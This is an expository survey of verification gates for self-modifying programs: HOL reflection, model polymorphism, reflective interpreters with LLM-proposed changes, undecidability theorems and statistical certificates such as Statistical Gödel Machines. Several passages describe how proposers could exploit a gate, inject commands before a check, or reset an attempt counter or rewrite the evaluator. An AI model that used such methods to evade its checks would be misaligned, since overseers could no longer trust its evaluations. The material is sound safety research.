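To approve a successor, the robot has to infer "this action is safe" from "the successor has a proof that this action is safe". A consistent theory cannot in general make this inference about its own proofs. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes a program that makes it with the help of an extra assumption. HOL is higher-order logic, which allows statements about functions and properties as well as individual objects. Given a statement φ, the program produces the theorem "if HOL proves φ, then φ", on the assumption that a large enough strongly inaccessible cardinal exists.

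The construction uses two copies of HOL. The proof assistant works in the outer copy. The inner copy is a description of HOL within the outer one, so its formulas and proofs are data that the outer copy can reason about. Two steps lead from an inner proof to an outer fact:

- **Soundness.** An earlier machine-checked theorem shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models, which are the mathematical structures that satisfy its axioms. The large cardinal provides the material for such a model.
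- **Correspondence.** Truth in a model is only a fact about the sets that make up the model. The program therefore builds a model in which each inner symbol stands for a faithful copy of its outer counterpart. It then proves that the inner formula is true in this model exactly when the outer statement is true.

Most of the work went into the second step, particularly into handling functions and types that users define for themselves.

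The program can produce its theorem even when φ is false, such as when φ is "0 = 1". HOL could not prove that theorem without the extra assumption.

The assumption also limits the method to a single use. The outer proof uses the large cardinal, but the inner proof may use only the ordinary axioms of HOL. A successor restricted to those axioms can't approve its own successor in the same way. With more cardinals, each larger than the last, the method works more than once, because someone who assumes n + 1 of them can trust proofs that assume n. This is another version of the countdown from T₇ to T₀.

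### Model polymorphism

Model polymorphism lets every successor use the same theory despite the countdown. Fallenstein and Kumar explain it using the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version.

A simple gate would require a proof that the update is safe until the next replacement. It would also check that the update either keeps the current replacement mechanism or removes it. The designers would then have to establish only once that the proof checker is sound and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true.

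The harder case is an update that may change the replacement mechanism too. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Let L(t) mean that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. The gate installs v only if it receives a HOL proof of this statement:

For every t, L(t) → Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's program proves that if HOL proves this statement, then L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v) for every t. Trusting the proof therefore costs one extra cardinal. The designers can now show that the original system, v₀, meets its own gate's standard:

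1. For t = 0, they verify v₀'s code without its replacement mechanism.
2. For t + 1, they assume L(t + 1). Any version v that v₀ installs has a HOL proof of the gate's statement.
3. Since L(t + 1) holds, they can trust that proof as far as Safe(t, v).
4. So v₀ is safe until it installs v, and v is safe for t more updates. This gives Safe(t + 1, v₀).

Trusting a proof uses up one cardinal, and installing a version uses up one update, so the two counts stay equal. The original system satisfies the same statement it requires of its successors, and a successor can use the same argument about its own successors. The theory and the gate can stay the same, whereas an agent that counts down through T₇ and T₆ must give each successor a weaker theory. The name comes from the proof, which may use a slightly different model of HOL for each value of t.

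Proving safety still requires a strong assumption. Safety for three updates depends on three cardinals, and safety for any number of updates depends on L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that it would be enough to assume a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is a much stronger assumption but not uncommon in set theory.

Like Fallenstein's endless sequence, the method suits a goal of avoiding harm better than a goal of eventually doing something good, because "no version overwrites the file" splits into a separate claim for each number of updates, while "some version presses the button" doesn't. A gate could require a proof that the button gets pressed for every value of t. The proof would then have to cover t = 0 without trusting a successor's proof, so this argument could not justify waiting.

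### How much they finished

By January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had many of the parts but no working self-improving robot.

| Part | State in January 2017 |
|---|---|
| CakeML, a programming language with a formal specification and a verified implementation | in place |
| Translation of functions from the logic into CakeML, with proofs | in place |
| Candle, a theorem prover that verifies itself | in progress |
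| Translation of statements into Candle's logic, with proofs | in place |
| Formal description of Botworld | in place |
| Design of the suggester-verifier agent | in place |
| Library for model polymorphism | in progress |
| Proof that the suggester-verifier agent is correct | partial |

The code is in a public repository called Botworld.HOL. A team that included Kumar later completed Candle and proved that it accepts only true theorems.

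One difficulty was running the suggester, which is a single step on paper but involves a program that the agent may have received or written only a moment earlier. The project solved this by splicing the suggester's code into the agent's program. The alternative was a built-in command that runs any code given to it as data, but a verified agent would need a formal account of what that command does and a verified implementation of it, and both were still research topics.

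The size of the proofs was another difficulty. The suggester's proof has to include, within the inner logic, a copy of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism. Doubling the number of definitions more than doubled the running time of the 2015 program. Kumar and Fallenstein began a replacement that treats as many definitions as possible as axioms. Axioms require more care, because a false one can make everything that depends on it worthless. The 2015 program did not support new axioms for this reason.

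Kumar and Fallenstein concluded that a self-improving Botworld agent looked possible but would take more effort than they had anticipated. They estimated 4 more person-years, on top of more than 25 for prerequisites. This is a rough figure from a slide, with no breakdown, but it applies to a toy world whose laws the designers know exactly. Kumar and Fallenstein also thought that proofs about AI were generally premature, because it was still unclear what the proofs should establish.

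### Comparing behaviour instead of utility

A gate can avoid some of this work by requiring the new program to agree with the old one. Fallenstein and Kumar discuss an existing example, the theorem prover Milawa, which can replace its entire proof checker. Milawa requires a proof that the old checker could prove every statement the new one can. The new checker may be much faster, but it can't prove anything the old one couldn't.

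This comparison avoids the Löbian obstacle because both sides are about provability. Milawa only has to prove that the new checker adds no theorems, not that the theorems are true. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest requiring a proof of soundness instead, which would let a new checker prove more than the old one. But a system that has to prove its successor's theorems true needs assumptions stronger than the successor's, so the large cardinals are needed again.

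*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming language that can change its own interpreter, the program that runs its code, and uses the old behaviour as the baseline. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change but must supply a proof. Lean, a proof assistant with a small trusted core, checks the proof.

The interpreter is a tower in which level 1 runs the user's program at level 0, level 2 runs level 1, and so on. In this language, (+ 1 2) means "apply + to 1 and 2". The rule for applying functions, called base-apply, is data at level 1, so a program can replace it while running. A replacement immediately changes how everything at level 0 behaves.

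The gate admits a new rule only if it is a conservative extension of the old one, which means that what worked before still works in the same way. Amin gives one example that passes and one that fails:

- **Numbers as multiplication.** Normally (2 3 4) fails, because 2 is not a function. The new rule multiplies the three numbers and returns 24. It handles every other call as before, so (+ 1 2) is still 3, and the gate admits it.
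- **Doubling every result.** This rule would turn 3 into 6. No proof of conservative extension exists, so the gate refuses it.

Amin, who publishes the code under the name namin, also has a simplified version of about 3,600 lines called *lean-emerald*. Its exact criterion is that the new rule must give the same result as the original rule on every call where the original succeeds. Without a gate to enforce this, installing the multiplication rule and then the doubling rule makes (2 3 4) return 48 and (+ 1 2) return 6.

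The simplified version also includes a proof that admitted changes are safe in combination. If a program ran successfully on the original interpreter and doesn't change the interpreter itself, it gives the same value after any sequence of admitted changes. The argument is the induction from the first section, with "agrees with the original wherever the original worked" in place of "scores at least as high".

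While the interpreter is running, the gate only checks whether a proposal is on a list of changes whose proofs Lean has already checked. If the list is empty, the gate rejects even the multiplication rule. The interpreter doesn't have to trust its own proofs, because its designers rely on Lean from outside the tower.

### Gaps around the proof

A longer version of the interpreter, namin's *lean-green*, uses the language model Claude to propose changes. Without a restrictive policy, it accepts a rule that returns the same value for every call, after which (+ 1 2) evaluates to 0. Under its strict policy, a proposed rule must pass a call to the current rule unless the call begins with a number. Lean has checked a proof that this policy preserves old behaviour, but the proof covers only the first change. No theorem covers the whole program that collects proposals and submits them to the gate.

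Lean has to process the model's text before the gate examines the resulting rule, so malicious commands in the text can take effect before the check. The documentation therefore describes this part as a demonstration, not a security boundary. Another possible attack was to switch to a weaker policy while the interpreter was evaluating a proposal, so the interpreter now fixes the policy before evaluation begins. The basic induction assumes that examining a proposal leaves the incumbent and its gate unchanged, and both problems violate that assumption.

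The gate can also change if the gate one level up approves. In *lean-grey*, namin proves that old behaviour survives at every level if every policy in the tower and every available replacement is sound. In a counterexample without this condition, a policy that accepts everything lets a program install a rule that makes basic operations return 0. It remains open whether a program inside the tower can establish the soundness condition. Each level can check changes to the level below but not to itself, so the difficulty resembles the one that the descending theories were meant to solve.

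### What each baseline lets through

The Botworld gate tests whether utility is at least as high as under the default, while Amin's tests whether old behaviour survives. For example, suppose an interpreter will receive 100 calls. By default, it would answer 90 correctly, answer 4 wrongly because of a mistake in subtraction, and return an error message for the other 6. The utility function gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an error message and −1 for a wrong answer, so the default scores 86. Suppose also that both gates can prove every true comparison.

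| Change | Score | Utility no lower than the default | Old behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the 6 failed calls correctly | 92 | accept | accept |
| Correct the subtraction | 94 | accept | reject |
| Correct the subtraction but break one other call | 92 | accept | reject |
| Answer the 6 failed calls wrongly | 80 | reject | accept |

The conservative gate avoids the risk of a badly chosen utility function because it doesn't use one, but it can't distinguish a mistake from intended behavior. The old interpreter returned a value for each subtraction, and any correction changes that value, so the gate rejects it. The utility gate accepts the correction, but it also allows a gain on four calls to offset damage to another. If the utility function rewarded large numbers, the utility gate could even accept the rule that doubles every result.

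The last row shows that preserving old behaviour isn't the same as preserving safety. This criterion doesn't count an error as a result, so a new rule may do anything with a call that used to fail. Suppose a payment program stops with an error whenever someone asks for more than $1,000. A conservative extension could pay out $1 million, because every payment that worked before still works. The criterion also doesn't limit running time. The theorem in *lean-green* requires the same result after some number of steps, not necessarily the same number, so it would allow a much slower rule.

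The simplified interpreter compares every change with the original rule rather than with the incumbent. After one change makes (2 3 4) return 24 by multiplication, a later change could make it return 9 by addition, because the original rule gave no result for that call. A gate that compared each change with the incumbent would reject the later change, protecting programs that had come to rely on 24. But if the first change had mistakenly made the call return 25, that gate would also reject the correction.

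## Why no automatic gate accepts exactly the improvements

The gates described so far all reject some good changes. Amin's interpreter, for example, can't correct a mistake in subtraction. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser and colleagues prove that no program can accept every real improvement and nothing else, even for a very simple score.

### The gate and the true score

Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a program and a gate as a function V(p, q), where p is the incumbent and q is the candidate. The function returns 1 to replace p with q and 0 to keep p. The gate is itself a program and must return an answer for every pair in finite time.

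The true score J measures what the designer cares about, and it may be uncomputable. The proof uses the score from the first section, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A candidate is therefore a strict improvement only if it scores 1 and the incumbent scores 0.

- The gate is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p).
- The gate is complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

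Theorem 1 of the paper states that no gate is both sound and complete. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

### A candidate that reverses the verdict

Take any gate V, and let p be a program that halts on input 0 and outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. The candidate q does the following on input 0:

1. It computes V(p, q), the gate's verdict on itself.
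2. If the verdict is "accept", it outputs 0. If the verdict is "reject", it outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text in this way. The first step always finishes, because the gate always gives an answer. There are two cases:

- The gate accepts q. Then q outputs 0, so J(q) = 0 and q is no improvement. The gate is not sound.
- The gate rejects q. Then q outputs 1, so J(q) = 1 and q is an improvement. The gate is not complete.

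Anyone can compute q's score by running V on the pair and reversing the answer. A second gate could do the same and so judge q correctly, but it would misjudge some other candidate.

The proof depends on the gate always giving an answer. A gate that was allowed to run forever could run q and accept it once q outputs 1. Because this p is known to score 0, such a gate would accept every improvement and nothing else, but it would never finish checking a candidate that runs forever.

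Moser and colleagues show that the same argument works for many other scores, provided that the score depends only on what a program computes and that some behaviour scores higher than another. The candidate q then runs the gate and behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. Success rate on a set of tasks and expected reward over a fixed number of steps both meet these conditions. The argument does not directly cover Schmidhuber's utility, because that utility can decrease with computing time and q takes time to run the gate. For such a score, the argument works only if the good behaviour still scores higher than the incumbent after the delay.

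### The weak criterion

The weak criterion, J(q) ≥ J(p), is trivial for an incumbent that scores 0. No program scores lower, so the gate can accept everything. But a similar proof works if the incumbent scores 1. Let p halt on input 0 and output 1, and let q reverse the gate's verdict as before:

- The gate accepts q. Then q outputs 0, so J(q) = 0, which is below J(p) = 1. The gate has accepted a harmful change.
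- The gate rejects q. Then q outputs 1, so J(q) = 1, which equals J(p). The gate has rejected a change that meets the criterion.

So no gate accepts exactly the changes that are no worse. A false acceptance also does more harm here than in the strict case, because it replaces a working program with a broken one. In the strict case, it only replaced one program that scored 0 with another.

Zhang and colleagues use Rice's theorem to reach a matching result. They show that if some programs reach a given performance threshold and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its expected performance reaches it. If the threshold is the incumbent's score, a program that reaches it meets the weak criterion.

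### What a proof gate misses

A gate that requires a proof that J(q) > J(p) accepts only improvements if its proof system is sound, but it is incomplete because it rejects improvements that the system cannot prove. Schmidhuber accepted that his machine would have to ignore unprovable improvements, and Moser and colleagues show that any fixed proof system leaves infinitely many improvements unprovable.

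The argument is about which pairs a program can list. A program can list every pair (p, q) that has a proof, by going through all possible proofs in order of length and printing the pair whenever a proof is valid. No program can list exactly the true improvements:

1. Suppose a program could list every pair for which J(q) > J(p), and no others.
2. Let q₁ be a program that simply outputs 1. Then (p, q₁) is on the list exactly when J(p) = 0.
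3. Another program can list everything that scores 1, by running all programs side by side and printing each one that outputs 1.
4. To find J(p) for any program p, one could run both lists and wait. Either p turns up on the list of programs that score 1, or (p, q₁) turns up on the list of improvements.
5. This would make J computable, and a gate that could compute J would be sound and complete. Theorem 1 rules that out.

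The list of provable pairs therefore leaves out some true ones. It must leave out infinitely many, because if only finitely many were missing, a programmer could complete the list by adding them by hand.

The hard part is showing that a program scores 0. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that anyone can confirm that a program halts by checking the record of its run. No finite record of a run can establish that a program never halts, because that is a fact about infinitely many steps.

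Under this simple score, the proof gate can always verify that a good candidate scores 1. If the candidate q outputs 1, its run proves that it scores 1, and if the incumbent p halts with any other output, its run proves that it scores 0. Any theory with basic arithmetic can use both records, so the gate misses an improvement only when p runs forever and the theory cannot prove that it will. The Gödel machine has a similar problem when it needs an upper limit on what its current searcher might still achieve.

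With other scores, the difficulty is in evaluating the candidate. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that should admit a program only if it never performs a forbidden operation. One of his examples is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, is true. If the incumbent performs the forbidden operation, a record of its run proves that it is unsafe, but nobody can currently prove that replacing it with this program would be an improvement.

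Pérez-Acle also shows that for any gate with a sound set of rules n bits long, some permitted program of about n bits has no certificate. Such a program contains a copy of the rules, searches for a certificate of its own safety, and opens the safe if it finds one. Because the rules are sound, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and is safe. Adding a rule that admits this program creates a longer set of rules, which misses another program.

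Counting missed improvements is still a poor way to measure how much a gate loses. Adding useless lines to a single program produces infinitely many variants of it, so a gate can miss infinitely many improvements while accepting infinitely many others.

A gate with a time limit also misses some improvements that have proofs. Kang and Kim consider a search that tries a limited number of candidate answers, such as proofs, and reports failure if none passes a check. If no algorithm can decide which problems have answers, the search reports failure on infinitely many problems that have one. This holds for any program that generates the candidates, however good they are, as long as it always produces the next one.

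### Searching for one improvement

Theorem 2 also rules out a search procedure that finds one improvement whenever the available proposals include one, even if the procedure can read the code of the program that generates the proposals. Such a procedure could be enough for a self-modifying program, which may not need to judge every candidate correctly.

The procedure must always finish and return either a real improvement from the list of proposals or, if the list contains no improvement, the answer "none". Moser and colleagues defeat it with a list whose first entry is a program q and whose other entries are copies of the incumbent p, which scores 0. Program q runs the procedure on this list and outputs 0 if the procedure picks q, and 1 otherwise.

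If the procedure picks q, q scores 0, so the procedure has returned a program no better than p. If it doesn't pick q, q scores 1 and is the only improvement on the list, so the procedure has either returned a copy of p or wrongly returned "none".

This result goes further than Rice's theorem, which is about classifying programs. The search procedure has to find only one good proposal, which is an easier task, but the program that makes the list can still exploit it.

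### Random, hidden and human gates

Making the gate random doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 for every pair. Another program could then follow every sequence of coin flips, add up the probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate if the total is at least 1/2. That program would be a deterministic gate that is sound and complete, which Theorem 1 rules out. The result does not apply to a gate that is usually right about typical proposals but fails on a few unusual ones. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* analyses the trade-off between false acceptances and accepted improvements for statistical gates of that kind.

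Designers can also keep a gate's code secret, so that nobody can deliberately write a program that reverses its verdict. The bad candidate still exists, so secrecy protects the gate only against particular attackers. That protection may weaken over time, since a proposer can learn to predict the gate's verdicts from its past decisions. A gate that stores earlier proposals has a bad candidate for each state of its memory. A gate made of several programs has one too, because a single program can simulate them all.

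The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because they require V to be a program. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on judgement from outside the loop. However, this limit on the theorems is not evidence that a person would judge difficult candidates correctly.

### How much the theorems rule out

Moser and colleagues say that their techniques are classical. For a fixed incumbent p, "better than p" is a non-trivial property of what a candidate q computes, so Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add an explicit bad candidate, the search version, and an account of which limits restore the guarantees. They also formalised the first three theorems in Lean, so a mistake in those proofs is unlikely.

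The theorems are worst-case results. They rule out a gate that is right about every program, but they don't show that a gate will fail on the proposals it receives. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and with programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper, and concluded that the problem arises with adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is only partly reassuring, because a self-improving program does not draw its proposals at random. If its proposer can predict the gate and benefits when a candidate passes, it has an incentive to look for the gate's mistakes.

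A designer can also restrict which rewrites the program can propose. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, note that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but that one can build a listable set of provably aligned models from a finite set of proven operations. A designer could similarly limit a self-modifying program to replacing its routines with entries from a library, each proved to do the same job in fewer steps. If the score rewards speed, a gate could correctly accept every such replacement, but the program could not propose improvements from outside the library.

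*On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts that designers can in theory avoid Rice's theorem by building a particular system with the properties they want. It argues that this is unlikely in practice because safety-minded researchers have only about a 1 per cent chance of creating an early general AI. That estimate relies on attendance figures for AI conferences, which are thin evidence. The argument is also about who will build such systems, so it doesn't count against the method for a designer who chooses to use it.

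### Adding time limits

A gate can be both sound and complete for a score it can compute. Moser and colleagues define a time-limited score J_T, which is 1 if a program halts on input 0 within T steps and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. They also limit the number of proposals and the time for generating each one.

A search can then run the incumbent, generate each proposal in turn, and run it for up to T steps. It returns the first proposal whose time-limited score is higher than the incumbent's. Theorem 3 states that this search always finishes, returns only improvements in J_T, and finds one if any proposal generated within the limits is an improvement. With 100 proposals and a limit of a million steps for each run and each generation, the search simulates at most 201 million steps.

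The candidate that reverses the verdict no longer causes a contradiction. It has to run the whole search to compute the verdict, which takes more than T steps, so its time-limited score is 0 and the search correctly rejects it by that measure. But if the candidate kept running, it would compute that verdict, reverse it, and output 1. Its true score is therefore 1, and the search has rejected a real improvement that J_T does not count.

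The limits make the problem finite, but it may still be impractical. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always correctly predicts the first T steps of a program must spend nearly T steps on some programs. If the checker were much faster, a program could run it on itself and still have time to do the opposite of the prediction.

Theorem 3 also extends to expected rewards, which most of the earlier designs compare. Moser and colleagues assume a fixed number of steps, a computing limit for each step, finite sets of actions and observations, and probabilities and rewards that are all fractions a program can calculate. The gate can then, in principle, add up the value of every possible future. But with 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are up to 10²⁰ futures, too many to check one by one.

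The fractions matter because no algorithm can always decide whether two computable real numbers are equal. If rewards can be arbitrary computable real numbers, the gate can calculate approximations and accept a candidate only when the approximations show a clear gap. The gate then stays sound but may reject a candidate that is only slightly better.

### Three accepted updates that halve the true score

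With one task, the time limit cannot make an accepted update harmful. A candidate passes the strict criterion only by outputting 1 in time, so every accepted candidate has the highest possible true score. With several tasks, the true score can fall after every accepted update, as Moser and colleagues show in Proposition 2.

The version with three updates has six tasks, numbered 0 to 5, and the right answer to each is 1. The true score counts all right answers, however long they take, while the time-limited score counts only those that arrive within T steps. When a program in the table answers late, it waits T + 1 steps before outputting 1.

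| Program | Right in time | Right but late | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 0, 1, 2 | none | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one right answer and makes another answer wrong. The gate registers the gain but not the loss, because the answer that became wrong was already too late to count.

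Requiring a proof would not prevent this, because the time-limited score does rise at each step and a short calculation proves it. The example also needs no adversary, since none of the four programs refers to the gate or depends on its verdict.

A single update can do even more damage. Suppose the first candidate answers task 0 in time and gets the other five wrong. It raises the time-limited score from 0 to 1, so the gate accepts it, but the true score falls from 6 to 1. Under the weak criterion, the gate could replace p₀ with a program that gets all six tasks wrong, because both have a time-limited score of 0.

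The loss in this example is limited because every answer that is right within T steps also counts toward the true score, so the true score can never be lower than the time-limited score. If the incumbent gives no right answers after T steps, its two scores are equal, and any candidate that beats it on the time-limited score also beats it on the true score. Accepting such a candidate can therefore lower the true score only when the incumbent gives some right answers after T steps. A test that sometimes counted wrong answers as right would not guarantee this lower bound on the true score.

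### Re-evaluating with a larger limit

Moser and colleagues suggest using the same short time limit in each round and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. If the longer limit leaves enough time for the late answers, p₀ scores 6 and p₃ scores only 3. The designer can then go back to p₀ if someone has kept a copy.

This does not control losses between re-evaluations. As the single-update example shows, one accepted change can remove almost all of the right answers, and the program may run for some time before the next full test. A larger limit has the same weakness as the original one, because the four programs in the table could wait a little longer than the new limit allows. Moser and colleagues say it is an open question how fast the true score can drift when the proposer adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

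Adding tests at each stage doesn't show that a program is right on all inputs either, even if every version passes them all. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, constructs a series of programs in which version t is right on inputs 0 to t and wrong on all later ones. If the tests at stage t cover inputs 0 to t, every version passes every test and fails on the next input. The programs do not get worse, since each is right on one more input than the last.

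For any program and fixed set of tasks, some time limit is long enough for the program to produce every right answer it ever will. No algorithm can find such a limit for every program, because running each program until its limit would then reveal its true score, which is uncomputable in general.

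## Statistical certificates and the slow decline of approved versions

No one can prove how often a program that reads brain scans will be right about future patients. Its makers can only test it on a sample of cases, and its accuracy on future patients may differ. A gate for such a program therefore has to rely on a statistical certificate, which is evidence that a change is an improvement, with a stated limit on the probability of error.

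Medical regulators already have to decide when such a program may change. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* describes their dilemma. Letting software keep learning after approval may expose patients to risks that develop later, but approving only a fixed version denies them the benefit of what the software could have learned. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that a manufacturer write an algorithm change protocol in advance and release any update that passes it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) pointed out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the proposal contained no specific protocol, and they compared several.

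### How small losses add up

Drug trials often use a non-inferiority test, which a new drug passes if the evidence shows that it is no more than a fixed margin ε worse than the existing one. For rewrites, this criterion is J(q) ≥ J(p) − ε, which is looser than the weak criterion. The induction from the first section then gives only J(pₙ) ≥ J(p₀) − nε after n updates. With a margin of 1 point, ten updates can lose 10 points even if every test gives the right answer. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep.

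Feng and colleagues use a stricter rule for software judged on several measures of quality. Two common measures are sensitivity, the share of ill people the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update is acceptable if it is no worse than the margin allows on both and better on at least one.

Bio-creep can still happen under this rule. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the original version scores 80 per cent on both sensitivity and specificity. The first update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, so it scores 77.5 and 81.25. The second does the reverse and scores 78.75 on both. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but the second is worse than the original on both measures. After ten of these alternating updates, both scores are down to 73.75.

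### Moving and fixed references

How much an approved program can lose depends on which version is the reference. Suppose the margin is 1 point on a single score, the original version scored 80, and an approved update raised the score to 90. The table gives the lowest score later updates could reach if every test is correct.

| Reference version | After one more update | After ten more updates |
|---|---|---|
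| The latest approved version (moving) | 89 | 80 |
| The original version (fixed) | 79 | 79 |
| Every version approved so far | 89 | 89 |

A moving reference protects recent gains but allows a slow decline. With a fixed reference, a single update can wipe out earlier gains (see the first section). Comparing each candidate with every approved version keeps the score within one margin of the best score so far.

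Feng and colleagues ran each simulation of these rules 50 times, with a margin of 5 points. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing updates like those in the sensitivity and specificity example, which look acceptable but slowly get worse. In another, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between 10 steps of decline and 10 of improvement.

| Rule | Final sensitivity, slow decline | Final sensitivity, rise and fall |
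|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Moving reference | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Fixed reference | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

The moving reference lost about 7 points in the first simulation. It did best in the second, because its test allowed a higher chance of error than the test against every approved version, so improvements passed more easily. The fixed reference approved about 43 versions in the second simulation, including many that were worse than the ones they replaced.

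Comparing each proposal with every approved version did well in both, but it can be slow to accept good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures, all the rules that allowed updates ended at about 80 per cent. But average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3 per cent with this rule, 77.1 per cent with the moving reference and 79.0 per cent when the simulation approved everything.

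China's medical regulator, the NMPA, combines the two references. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, medical software may not learn while in use, and an update based on new training data needs a new review if its performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. Otherwise the manufacturer can handle the update itself. The reference therefore stays fixed through minor updates and moves at each registration.

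This limits bio-creep between registrations, but it reverses the burden of proof used in a non-inferiority test. A drop from 45 right answers in 50 to 41 is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so the update could count as minor. It would fail a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, because the result does not show that the true loss is below 5 points.

### A lifetime budget for mistakes

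*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof of the Gödel machine's target theorem with a statistical test. The test compares each candidate with the incumbent, so the reference changes whenever a candidate is accepted, but it requires strict improvement, with no margin. If every acceptance is correct, the score can only rise. The remaining danger is a false acceptance, which here means accepting a candidate no better than the incumbent.

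Testing each candidate at the usual 5 per cent level does not control this danger over the system's lifetime, because occasional mistakes add up (see the first section).

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) therefore has a fixed error budget, δ, for its whole life. It works as follows:

1. The program looks for promising candidates by any method, using development data.
2. It picks one and freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
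3. It sets aside part of the budget, αₖ, for this attempt, which is number k.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh examples and installs the candidate only if the test passes at level αₖ.
5. It records the attempt as spent, even if the candidate failed or the test was interrupted.

The examples must be fresh because the program picked the candidate for doing well on the development data, and some of that success may be luck. Both versions run on the same examples, so an unusually hard batch does not favour either.

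One possible budget is αₖ = δ/[k(k+1)]. Since 1/[k(k+1)] = 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first n attempts use a total of δ × n/(n+1), which is always less than δ. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045.

Wu and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the probability of ever making a false acceptance is then at most δ. If candidate k is no improvement, the gate accepts it with probability at most αₖ. The probability of at least one such mistake is at most the sum of the αₖ, which is at most δ. The attempts don't have to be independent, so the proposer may learn from everything that happened before, as long as each test is valid given that history.

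A corollary uses the induction from the first section to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change raises the score, so the incumbent's score never falls. The induction's other assumptions still apply, including a fixed scoring function. The corollary does not guarantee that the gate will accept any change.

### Turning comparisons into a certificate

One of the tests works like a series of bets on the candidate. Suppose the candidate wins or loses each comparison. A gambler starts with $1 and always stakes 20 per cent of the current total, so a win multiplies the total by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the total ever reaches $1/α is at most α.

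The gate accepts the candidate when the total reaches that level. With a lifetime budget of 5 per cent, the gambler needs $40 at the first attempt, which takes at least 21 wins in a row, and $2,200 at the tenth, which takes at least 43.

The gate can check the total several times and stop as soon as it is high enough. An ordinary test with a fixed sample size does not allow this, because each extra check gives a useless candidate another chance to pass.

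### What the certificate leaves out

SGM compares the average scores of two frozen programs, whereas the Gödel machine compares everything that would follow from accepting or rejecting a rewrite, including what its searcher would find later. SGM can therefore accept a change that raises the current score but makes later improvements harder to find, and it has no counterpart to the Global Optimality Theorem.

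A change can also pass on its average score while causing rare disasters. On a scale from 0 to 1, a disaster can lower the score by at most 1 in the case where it happens. A change that causes a disaster in one of every 1,000 cases still passes if it gains 0.01 in each of the others.

SGM doesn't need axioms about the world, but its examples must represent the conditions the program will face. If the pumping machine from the earlier section compared pumps only over ten steps, starting each time with a full well, the faster pump would always win. The gate would install it, and the well would run dry after 200 steps, as it did when the machine relied on a false axiom. The certificate also covers only the chosen score, which may not fully reflect the true one.

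The designer must also decide whether the certificate covers a single trained model or the procedure that trains it. Testing one trained model on new examples measures only that model's performance. Because training involves chance, the same procedure could produce a worse model next time. To certify the procedure, the designer has to run it repeatedly and compare the results.

The guarantee can fail if conditions change over time. Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. Under their rule, which compares each proposal with every approved version, sensitivity ended at 63.3 per cent, while the original version would have scored 77.3 per cent at that point.

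A self-improving program may cause such changes itself. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the SGM gate for agents whose updates alter the data they later learn from. It adds a correction for this effect, but Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee still holds. He notes that breaking a theorem's assumptions removes the guarantee without showing that the conclusion is false. He left this gate out of the live experiments because it took too long to run, so they don't test whether the guarantee holds.

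### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Wu and colleagues require a protected layer that no candidate can change or bypass. It contains the evaluator, access to the confirmation data, the test code and the record of the budget spent.

The record of attempts matters as much as the evaluator. If a rewrite could reset the attempt counter to 1, every test would run at the 0.025 level, and 100 useless candidates with independent errors could have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one false acceptance. A rewrite that changed the evaluator could do more damage, for example by giving every later candidate a perfect score.

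The Gödel machine has no such boundary and may rewrite even its proof searcher. SGM cannot rewrite its verifier, so it never has to approve a new one. Because its score also does not account for later rewrites, the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

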